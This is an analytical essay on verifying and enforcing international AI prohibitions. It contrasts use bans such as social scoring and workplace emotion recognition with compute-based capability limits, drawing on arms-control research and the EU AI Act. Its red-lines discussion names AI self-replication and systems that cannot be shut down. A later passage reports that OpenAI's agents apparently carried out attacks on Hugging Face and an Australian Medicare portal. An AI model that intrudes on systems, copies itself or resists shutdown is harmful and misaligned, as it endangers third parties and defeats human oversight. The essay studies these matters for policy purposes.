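# Verifying and enforcing AI use bans and AI capability prohibitions: one compliance system or two

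## Two kinds of AI prohibition and what policing them involves

Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) contain two kinds of prohibition. Some forbid a particular use of AI, whatever system performs it. For example, a ban on social scoring by public authorities forbids government offices to rate people on their general conduct and then treat them worse because of the rating. Other prohibitions forbid making or running AI systems with abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure the abilities of a system that does not exist yet, so drafters often limit a measurable quantity instead, such as the amount of computation used to train a system. Campaigners have called for agreements that include both kinds, and any such agreement needs a way to check whether its parties comply.

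If a welfare office broke the first rule, the evidence would be a letter cutting someone's benefits, the office's records of what data went into her rating, and testimony from officials about how far they relied on it. The software might be a simple statistical model on an ordinary server, and the same software could lawfully flag duplicate claims, so an inspector who examined only the machine would learn little. Most of the argument would be about whether the rating's purpose and effect made it a social score or a routine fraud check. The person who lost her benefits may know nothing about the software, but she knows about the loss and has a reason to complain.

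Suppose a company breaks the second rule by training a system past the limit. Nobody has lost anything yet. The company's purpose is irrelevant, so a run meant to produce a medical research tool still breaks the rule. The evidence would be how many chips the company ran and for how long, along with its purchase records, electricity use and machine logs. Inspectors can't reliably tell from the finished system how much computation went into it. Timing also matters more than it does for the first rule, because once training ends, the prohibited system exists and its owner can copy it onto ordinary storage drives.

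The ban on social scoring is a *use ban*, a rule that forbids a particular application of AI. The computation limit is a *capability prohibition*, a rule that forbids developing, holding or running AI with specified dangerous abilities, and it uses computation as a proxy for those abilities. *Verification* means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations, and *enforcement* means stopping, remedying or punishing an established breach. A *compliance system* is all the arrangements for finding, judging and responding to breaches under an agreement. "Verification" is an arms-control word, and lawyers who work on use bans more often speak of complaints, supervision and remedies, but the definition covers their work too. For example, a court verifies compliance when it hears evidence about the welfare office and enforces the ban when it orders the office to stop.

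### Chips, training runs and FLOP

A modern AI system is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. The developer starts with more or less random values, and a computer then adjusts them by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with the real text, and shifting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of pieces of text, and the whole process is called a training run. Training runs use specialised chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and developers of the largest systems link tens of thousands of these chips in data centres.

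The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Compute* is the total number of such operations that go into training or running a system. (Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. A training limit concerns the total.) For the most common kind of language model there is a simple estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

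where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters that are active at each step, and D the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

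The same figure can also be calculated from the hardware. A current high-end chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 30,000 chips need a little over three months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A training run at that limit would therefore occupy a large building full of expensive equipment for the whole period.

That physical footprint is one reason compute is used as a proxy for capability. Another is that, for years, systems trained with more compute have generally been more capable across a wide range of tasks. A third is that developers know a training run's planned compute before it begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. For these reasons, at least one draft international agreement on superintelligence makes a compute limit a central rule.

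Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems each year unless someone lowers it. Developers can also make a finished system more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict. A small model specialised in biology could be dangerous even if its training used far less compute than the limit allows. The limit is a precaution, and a huge model that exceeds it could be harmless, so an inspector who finds a breach may not have found a dangerous system.

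### What the proposals contain

The most prominent recent proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, freely mixes use bans with capability prohibitions. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the call, which appeared on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch. By July 2026 the signatories had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

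The text of the Call does not name any specific prohibition. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, but they publish ten examples, six under "AI uses" and four under "AI behaviors". The right-hand column below sorts these examples by the definitions above.

| Example | What it would forbid | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use ban |
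| Lethal autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use ban |
| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use ban |
| Human impersonation | Using or deploying systems that pass as human without disclosure | Use ban |
| Children's safety | Using AI to make child sexual abuse material or to manipulate minors | Use ban |
| Superhuman persuasion | Deploying systems that out-persuade human experts and manipulating large populations with them | Both at once |
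| Cyber attack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability prohibition, from release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons | Capability prohibition, from deployment |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Capability prohibition, from development |
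| Termination | Developing systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control of them | Capability prohibition, from development |

Only the last two of the ten items extend to development. For whoever designs the compliance part, this matters as much as the heading an item falls under, because a regulator can police a deployment rule at release, but a development rule requires somebody to know what is happening inside a laboratory that has released nothing. None of the ten is a compute limit. The organisers name abilities but don't say how to measure them, and a compute limit is one possible way to do that.

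The two kinds of prohibition also differ in who supports them. For the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, the organisers cite the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted in 2021. That support is very broad, but a recommendation creates no binding duty, and the states that adopted it gave nobody a right to inspect or sue them. For the ban on self-replication, the organisers cite a statement that scientists, including Chinese and American ones, issued in Beijing in 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement calls for limits on systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight, but it represents the views of its signatories, not of any government. States took a partial step on capabilities at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, where 27 countries and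 the European Union undertook to identify thresholds of risk that developers should not cross without effective safeguards, but did not set those thresholds.

Surveillance has not remained central to the campaign, despite broad support on paper for restricting it. The organisers report that the same six concerns came up at each of their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. Social scoring and mass surveillance are not among them, although they are the only pair on the campaign's list that 193 states have condemned and that European Union law already restricts through its list of prohibited practices.

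Some red lines don't fit neatly into either category. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance as an example of both a use ban and a rule on system behaviour. The use ban forbids anyone to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces. The behaviour rule requires developers to build systems that never track the neighbours or monitor the street, even when a user tells them to. A developer breaks the second rule by building a system that would agree to such a request, even if no surveillance ever takes place. The system may still have every ability that surveillance requires, so compliance depends on whether it refuses. Regulators cannot check this by counting chips, and there may be no victim to complain.

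The evidence has to come from testing the system. The essay proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, as the operators of nuclear plants must prove very low rates of failure. On whether the developers of today's language models could do so, it says "probably they cannot". Developers do not understand the inner workings of these models well enough, and a good average test score proves little when determined users look for the one prompt that defeats the safeguards. The essay concludes that developers must then find safer designs. Applied literally, this requirement would keep much of the industry's present output off the market. States that did not want this result would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the compliance body would then check whether developers had provided it.

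Some of these rules are also harder to define than others. The essay contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable acts such as copying, with "power-seeking", where a tester would have to decide whether a system that acquires more computing power for a harmless task has broken the rule. It suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area case by case. For compliance purposes, most of these behavioural rules are closer to capability prohibitions, since the evidence lies with the system and its developer. Impersonation is an exception, because someone fooled by a machine may find out and object.

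### Where governments stand

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to little on AI beyond talking about it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each government's version of the announcement, and neither passage prohibits anything. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council used "AI"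 and promised the exchange in November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would help prepare for a capability prohibition, but they fall far short of one. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but as of 4 December it was unclear from press coverage whether it had taken place.

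The nearest thing to a new prohibition came out of the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is a use ban, and it resembles a 2024 understanding between the two countries' leaders to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. But Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of "major military actions", which are very different rules. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.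 An outsider would need to see inside a military chain of command to know whether either side was keeping the agreement.

Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yet UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that after meeting Xi, he told Fox News they both wanted AI regulated for safety. That same week his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. An agreement to count chips would thus have to begin with the United States and China, while the United States is trying to keep the best chips from China.

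The organisers of the Global Call hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to meet in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document defining clear and verifiable red lines. A UNESCO network of academics and civil-society groups also has a subgroup working on red lines. The organisers' timetable is more modest than the Call's wording suggests. By the end of 2026, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. The American and Chinese steps so far amount to neither. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

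### One compliance system or two

The organisers of the Global Call sketch how enforcement might work. A treaty would harmonise the rules, and national regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and impose penalties. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could check that systems from any company or country respect the red lines. It is easy to picture such a body enforcing a ban on self-replicating systems, but much harder to picture it enforcing a ban on social scoring, because its inspectors would have to work out why a welfare office cut someone's benefits. Their sketch also includes no way for that person to bring a case to the inspectors.

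An agreement that contains both kinds of prohibition could have one institution police them all, set up two unconnected institutions, or set up two that share only some functions, such as a secretariat or a technical laboratory. Governments might open their data centres to inspectors more readily if the same inspectors did not also report on their police. But separate compliance systems could leave the use bans with the weaker one. The agreement would also still have to assign responsibility for the red line on superhuman persuasion, which a government or company breaks only if it both deploys an AI system of a certain ability and uses it against a population.

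## Who can see a breach

A designer needs to know who would notice each kind of breach before choosing between one institution and two, because courts and inspectorates can't act on violations that nobody has found. Who can find a violation varies by prohibition. When the victims already know, public money does the most good by helping them complain. Violations that nobody outside the organization knows about require on-site inspections.

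### Victims as monitors

Older treaties faced the same problem. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) sought to explain why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has inspectors while most human rights treaties collect little beyond governments' reports on themselves. She attributes the difference to whether the victims of a breach can detect it with little effort or expense, and whether their own government wants it exposed.

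A breach is cheap to detect only if the victim can see both the harm and where it came from. An exporter whose goods are turned away by a foreign customs office sees both. Fishermen can see that their catch has shrunk, but not whose boats took too much. When a factory releases gases that thin the ozone layer, the people it harms feel nothing at the time. In the fishing and ozone cases, somebody has to pay for an investigation.

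A government's attitude to a breach depends on who is harmed. States protect themselves when a breach threatens their own security. They usually defend their firms and citizens against a foreign government, unless a stronger domestic interest opposes doing so. But when a government abuses its own people, the state that should represent the victims is the one at fault. Dai combines the two considerations to predict who will monitor.

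| | Victims can detect the breach cheaply | Victims cannot detect it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Their government wants it exposed | Victims detect it and governments bring the case (world trade rules) | The treaty's own organisation inspects (International Monetary Fund, NPT) |
| Their government does not | Victims detect it and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) publicise it (human rights treaties) | NGOs do most of the detecting (many environmental treaties) |

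The International Monetary Fund belongs in the top right because creditor governments stand to lose money when a borrower drops the economic measures it promised, but they can't easily detect this from abroad. Local banks and state-owned firms might see it, but the measures hurt them, so they have no wish to report it. The Fund therefore sends staff to the country to check the figures. A secret nuclear weapons programme is even harder to detect, because other states feel no effect until there is a test. South Africa kept about twenty years of nuclear work out of public view.

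In trade, firms do most of the monitoring. A company that runs into an illegal barrier tells its government, which decides whether to file a complaint. The World Trade Organization also reviews its members' policies periodically, but Dai cites practitioners who say the reviews were never meant to judge whether those policies break the rules. Human rights victims can't turn to their own government for this kind of help. In Nigeria, two lawyers founded the Civil Liberties Organization in 1987, and its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons to document the cases of people held without charge or trial. Their report drew in the press and then international groups. In environmental treaties, NGOs often have to discover the breach themselves, as Greenpeace did when it caught Russia dumping low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But NGOs choose which parties to investigate and leave many unchecked.

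Dai explains which arrangements states tend to create when money is short and motives are mixed, but she does not claim that these arrangements catch the most breaches. She also warns against copying them from one field to another. Reformers who want NPT-style inspectors for environmental treaties, for example, overlook governments' wish to protect their own industries. The same objection applies to an AI inspectorate with authority over use bans. A government that votes to let inspectors examine foreign police forces also opens its own to inspection, and most governments care more about avoiding that than about having other countries' forces inspected.

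Her notion of a cheap monitor is also narrow, because it covers only the effort of detecting a breach. A person who detects one easily may still suffer badly for reporting it. Dai notes that a victim of abuse who complains may be abused more. A worker who reports her employer's software runs a similar risk.

### What treaties provide for

Research on the US Congress distinguishes two ways to find problems. In a "police patrol" the overseer goes looking for them, and with a "fire alarm" the overseer waits for someone affected to complain. In an unfinished draft, *Information and International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) add a third, self-help, where a state uses its own satellites or seismometers. They expect self-help where anyone can observe the behaviour, fire alarms where the victims know about it, and police patrols where the facts are secret.

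The draft covers 235 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, 134 of which set up some system for monitoring compliance. Of the economic agreements with monitoring, 63 per cent start it only after somebody alleges a breach, compared with 14 per cent of the security agreements. The contrast between types of agreement is largest for on-site inspection. Among agreements that say someone will collect compliance data, the draft's percentages imply that 15 of 18 security agreements provide for inspections, compared with 3 of 19 human rights agreements.

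Those numbers are small, and they support a division of labour more than a strict separation. Over half of the monitored human rights agreements combine regular monitoring with a response to allegations, a larger share than in any other field. (Regular monitoring here includes states reporting on themselves, so it need not involve an inspector.) States, as well as individuals, can raise the alarm. Koremenos and Raustiala count the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a fire alarm because any party may ask for an inspection on another's territory. A challenge inspection, the short-notice visit that a suspicious party can demand, therefore combines the fire alarm and the patrol, because one party's suspicion leads to an inspection.

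The draft's statistical tests show that states are more likely to include monitoring in an agreement when they expect difficulty telling who has complied. When no other obstacle to cooperation is present, the estimated probability of a monitoring clause rises from 44 to 92 per cent with that uncertainty. States give the monitoring to someone else mainly when they also have reasons to cheat or to fear cheating. In those cases, uncertainty raises the probability that they delegate it from about 33 to 71 per cent. Koremenos and Raustiala do not test their prediction about alarms and patrols in the same way.

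The coding covers what treaties provide for, which can differ a good deal from what happens. NGOs have a formal monitoring role in only a tenth of the human rights agreements and in none of the others. Yet Dai quotes a judgement that the UN's human rights system depended almost completely on information from NGOs. A drafter who copied only the formal clauses would miss the NGOs' part in making that system work.

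### What inspectors would also see

Detecting a secret breach requires inspectors, but they may learn more than they need to check compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that it endangers the other.

Their model has two states. One can secretly build up its arms. The other can put up with this, respond with force or an arms build-up of its own, or offer concessions in return for restraint. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race, but the first state will keep to it only if cheating doesn't pay. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the condition for a deal without inspectors is:

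[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a covert attempt succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the cheating side gains from success, compared with its position after punishment. S is the total value the deal saves, and therefore the most the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw after a breach. The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating is discovered, since in the model everyone can see a finished weapon.

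Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1, and a covert attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success per period. The right-hand side is then 4, and the monitor must catch at least a third of unfinished attempts for the deal to hold. If the chance of success doubles and nothing else changes, the monitor must catch seven-eighths of them. Fast programmes therefore need much closer watching than slow ones. A very large training run can be over in a few months, whereas a battleship took years to build.

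If satellites and spies can't detect enough, the suspected state can let inspectors in, which makes a breach easier to detect. But inspections may also improve the other side's prospects in a war or arms race, because inspectors learn where the state's assets are and how well they are guarded. Past a certain point, the inspecting state would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than that state can safely allow, no level of inspection suits both sides.

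Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But their model assumes that enough access makes detection certain and that monitors never raise a false alarm. The first assumption is optimistic for AI if a state can hide a data centre. The second fails for most use bans, because an honest inspector can mistake a routine fraud check for social scoring.

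Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of history. In Iraq, the government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal those programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, and a search of his palaces would have shown how to get past the guards. He had reason to worry because the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have opened up and there would have been no war in 2003. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support their claim about his motives, but nobody can now test their claim about the war because it depends on how the US government would have reacted to full access.

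Between the world wars, the great naval powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that close inspection could work, and France wanted more of it. Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

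The terms of an inspection can change the outcome, as they did in the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit almost any missile facility at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower checks. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that some cheating might go undetected but judged the risk tolerable.

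These cases were not a random sample, although the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They still offer a lesson for a training limit. An inspector with unrestricted access to a data centre might see chip layouts, customers' work, military projects and the parameters of a valuable model, but needs to know only how much training took place. A device that reported only that would be easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that would report only on compliance, but Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspection teams shows that states will want more than a promise of neutrality.

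The trade-off is worst for a ban on secret surveillance by the state. As in Iraq, the office under inspection may be the one that keeps the government in power. An arms treaty makes the other side safer in return for negotiating access. A foreign government gains much less from learning that its neighbour spies on its own citizens, so it has little reason to offer concessions for the right to inspect.

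### Telling the forbidden version from the lawful one

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on how closely the forbidden activity resembles a lawful one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspections also reveal more about other activities when the technology is deeply integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear plants mostly stand apart from other industry, so inspectors can look closely without learning much about a country's army.

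These properties can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s long-range missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile agreement that followed, but by then the missiles were also easier to tell apart from space rockets.

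The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1970s armed forces and civilian industries depended on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

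AI looks more like satellites than nuclear plants, because the same chips can train a medical model, run a chatbot or support an intelligence service, and data centres serve customers across the economy. A compute limit helps in part, since the size of a training run is easier to check than its purpose. Inspectors still have to distinguish a prohibited run from several permitted ones, or from answering users' queries. Checking only the largest sites would put fewer unrelated secrets at risk, but smaller sites would then need another form of scrutiny.

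An inspector can rarely detect a breach of a use ban from the software alone. Software that infers a worker's mood from her face may closely resemble software that warns a driver who is falling asleep. The inspector has to find out what the employer does with the result, and the worker's colleagues may know that better than an engineer would.

### Five breaches compared

The table below applies these considerations to five possible breaches. Emotion recognition means software that infers feelings from faces, voices or behaviour, and covert manipulation means steering people's choices by methods they don't notice.

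| Breach | What victims can see | Does their government want it found? | Lawful activity it resembles | What an inspection might expose | Who is likely to see it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Often a camera, score or reprimand; sometimes not the software behind it | Usually, unless the state is the employer | Fatigue warnings | Staff records and trade secrets | Workers, unions, managers |
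| Social scoring by a public authority | A lost benefit or permit; not always the score | Often not, since a public body is at fault | Fraud checks | Welfare files and official data links | Claimants, caseworkers, advisers |
| Covert manipulation | Little, while it works | Yes against a foreign culprit; no if the government is behind it | Advertising and campaigning | Platform designs and users' data | Platform staff, outside researchers |
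| Secret mass surveillance | Usually nothing | No, if its own agencies do it | Targeted surveillance under a warrant | Intelligence methods and the government's own protection | Insiders, overseers with security clearance |
| Unauthorised training run | Nothing, since no harm has occurred yet | Other states do; the host may be unaware or complicit | A permitted training run | Model parameters, customers' work, military projects | The developer, the data-centre operator |

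Only the first two rows come close to the usual picture of a use ban, in which victims report breaches, and even there a victim may not know what harmed her. A claimant whose payments have stopped may blame a clerk when the cause was an automated score, and Dai's test requires her to see both the harm and its source. A rule that made the authority explain its decision and disclose any automated score would make her a much better monitor, at far lower cost than a team of inspectors.

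Bans on covert manipulation and secret surveillance are use bans too, but they can't rely on victims to complain. If a campaign of manipulation succeeds, people take the resulting opinions for their own. Dai treats human rights victims as monitors who need little effort to detect abuse because they experience it directly, and secret surveillance removes that advantage. It belongs in the bottom right of her grid, with the environmental treaties, but NGOs can't help as they do there, since Greenpeace can follow a ship at sea but not a database query inside an intelligence agency. Some courts let people challenge secret surveillance without proving that it affected them, but insiders and overseers with security clearance still have to uncover the programme. The ban therefore needs some form of patrol, which the government has the strongest reasons to refuse.

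Who can detect a training run that exceeds the limit depends largely on whether the host government knows about it. If a company hides the run from all governments, including its own, the national regulator and foreign inspectors want the same information. If the government ordered the run, its regulator can't report on it independently, and other states must rely on intelligence or inspections. An agreement that treated both cases alike would either use foreign inspectors where a national regulator could have done the job or trust a regulator controlled by the government that broke the limit.

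Two incidents in 2026 show that an AI developer can have evidence of harm or its source that the victim lacks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably been responsible. Hugging Face saw the harm first, but OpenAI had the evidence that identified the source. Australia's government learned of an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, only when OpenAI told it, even though a national government has far more technical help than a welfare claimant can call on.

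Neither incident breached an international AI ban. Both became known because a company disclosed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies stay silent. In both, the developer held the decisive records. An agreement could require developers to keep such records, report serious incidents promptly to the victim and a regulator, and let staff report directly when managers do not. These duties would support both a use ban and a capability prohibition, and a state could accept them without opening its data centres to foreign inspectors.

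## Enforcing use bans through complaints, regulators and courts

Suppose a call-centre worker in the European Union (EU) gets a poor monthly score for "warmth", though no customer has complained. A colleague says that new software monitors the calls, and she suspects that it judges her feelings from her voice. If she is right, her employer is breaking Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 5 lists the practices that the Act bans outright.

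Article 5 forbids AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, and an employer may record expressions as long as the software does not infer emotions from them. *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?*, a Polish press article from Forsal.pl, reports that the European Commission (the EU's executive) gives analysing call-centre workers' faces and voices as an example of a banned use. Calling the software a training aid does not make it lawful, and the safety exception does not cover analysing faces to prevent burnout.

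The worker knows her score and perhaps the name of the product. She doesn't know whether the software reacts to her tone or only searches a transcript for words like "sorry", which would not involve biometric data. An employer who uses emotion recognition lawfully must tell the people exposed to it, but one who is breaking the ban has a reason to hide it. Her complaint will therefore rest on suspicion, and someone else will have to find out how the software works.

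### Who can complain, and to whom

Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's unofficial consolidation of the Act after its July 2026 amendments. The worker does not have to show that the software harmed her, or even that it scored her. Her union could complain instead, without naming her.

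The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and gives her no right to a decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by contrast lets a complainant take a data protection authority to court if it leaves her without news for three months. Her voice is personal data, so she would do well to complain under both laws.

Her AI Act complaint goes to a *market surveillance authority*, a national regulator that checks products and can order them off the market. A country may have several. In Denmark, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* assigns the bans on emotion recognition, social scoring and manipulation to the digital agency, and those on crime prediction and sorting people by biometric traits to the data protection authority.

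The Commission's AI Office may handle part of the case. Besides supervising general-purpose AI models, it polices some finished systems, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying model. It has authority over the customer only if the customer and maker belong to the same corporate group. The Office could therefore pursue the software company while the national authority pursued the call centre. A national authority can ask the Office to look into the part of a case that falls under the Office's authority, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

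The AI Office's online complaints tool requires complainants to identify themselves, describe the incident and say where it happened, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Office reviews the complaint in confidence and may pass it to a national authority. A second tool accepts anonymous reports, but the Office built it for people with a professional connection to the AI providers it supervises, such as engineers and contractors. A call-centre worker whose employer bought an AI system would usually not qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation against workers who report breaches, applies to the AI Act and gives her some protection, but her manager could still guess who complained.

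### What the authority can demand and order

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a guide for the public, lists access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code among the authorities' powers. But the law's clauses on training data and source code cover only *high-risk* systems, a category of lawful but regulated AI that includes software for monitoring workers' performance. An authority can have the source code of such a system only if it needs it to check the high-risk requirements and other tests have not settled the matter. Osborne Clarke's text has no matching clause for banned practices. An authority could argue that emotion recognition counts as high-risk wherever it is legal, so the same product may fall into both categories. But the company would still have an argument for refusing, and the high-risk rules themselves don't apply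 until December 2027.

This gap would matter little in the call-centre case. The EU's general market surveillance law, which also covers AI systems, allows authorities to demand documents and technical information, inspect premises without notice and obtain products under a cover identity to test them. The AI Act extends these powers to companies that use AI as well as those that make it. The employer's contract, the software's settings and the instructions to managers would probably reveal more than the code. An inspector could also have someone read the same sentence in a cheerful voice and then in a flat one. If the "warmth" score changes, the employer would struggle to argue that the software only counts words.

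An authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on the national market and must tell the Commission and the other member states. They have 30 days to object in an Article 5 case, instead of the three months allowed for other breaches. If any of them objects, the Commission has 60 days from the notification to decide, instead of six months. Once the Commission upholds a contested ban, every member state must restrict the system, so a complaint about a system used in one call centre can end that system's sale across the Union. All these deadlines start after the authority has established a breach or imposed a measure. The Act sets no deadline for the investigation, where a complaint based on suspicion is most likely to stall.

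The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies, so a call-centre firm with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. If the worker's employer were a ministry, it might not be fined, although the authority could still order it to stop.

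None of this money goes to the worker. The employer can challenge an order or a fine in the national courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine from the AI Office. If the worker wants compensation or a corrected personnel record, she has to sue under employment or data protection law, and national procedure determines what she must prove. The EU also allows collective lawsuits under the AI Act, but through a directive that protects consumers, so her union would need another legal basis. The regulator may help her most through its findings, which she could use as evidence.

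### Enforcement of Article 5 so far

Article 5 contained eight bans when it took effect, and the July 2026 amendments added two more.

| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Must distort behaviour and make significant harm likely | 2 February 2025 |
| Exploiting age, disability or a person's social or economic situation | Same as above | 2 February 2025 |
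| Social scoring | Must lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Building facial recognition databases from the internet or CCTV | Only untargeted collection | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety exception | 2 February 2025 |
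| Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Excludes some labelling of lawfully acquired data | 2 February 2025 |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Listed searches and threats, normally with prior authorisation | 2 February 2025 |
| Realistic intimate images of a person without consent | See below | 2 December 2026 |
| Child sexual abuse material | See below; some national legal defences | 2 December 2026 |

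The first bans applied for eighteen months before the rules on enforcing them took effect on 2 August 2026. Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note, Marcelin (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points in March 2026. The list marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption.

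That count understates how many authorities exist. The same list has a blank for Denmark, although the country's digital agency has published detailed guidance and carried out checks. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirmed in May that states were still designating authorities. A worker in a country without one would have had nobody to complain to.

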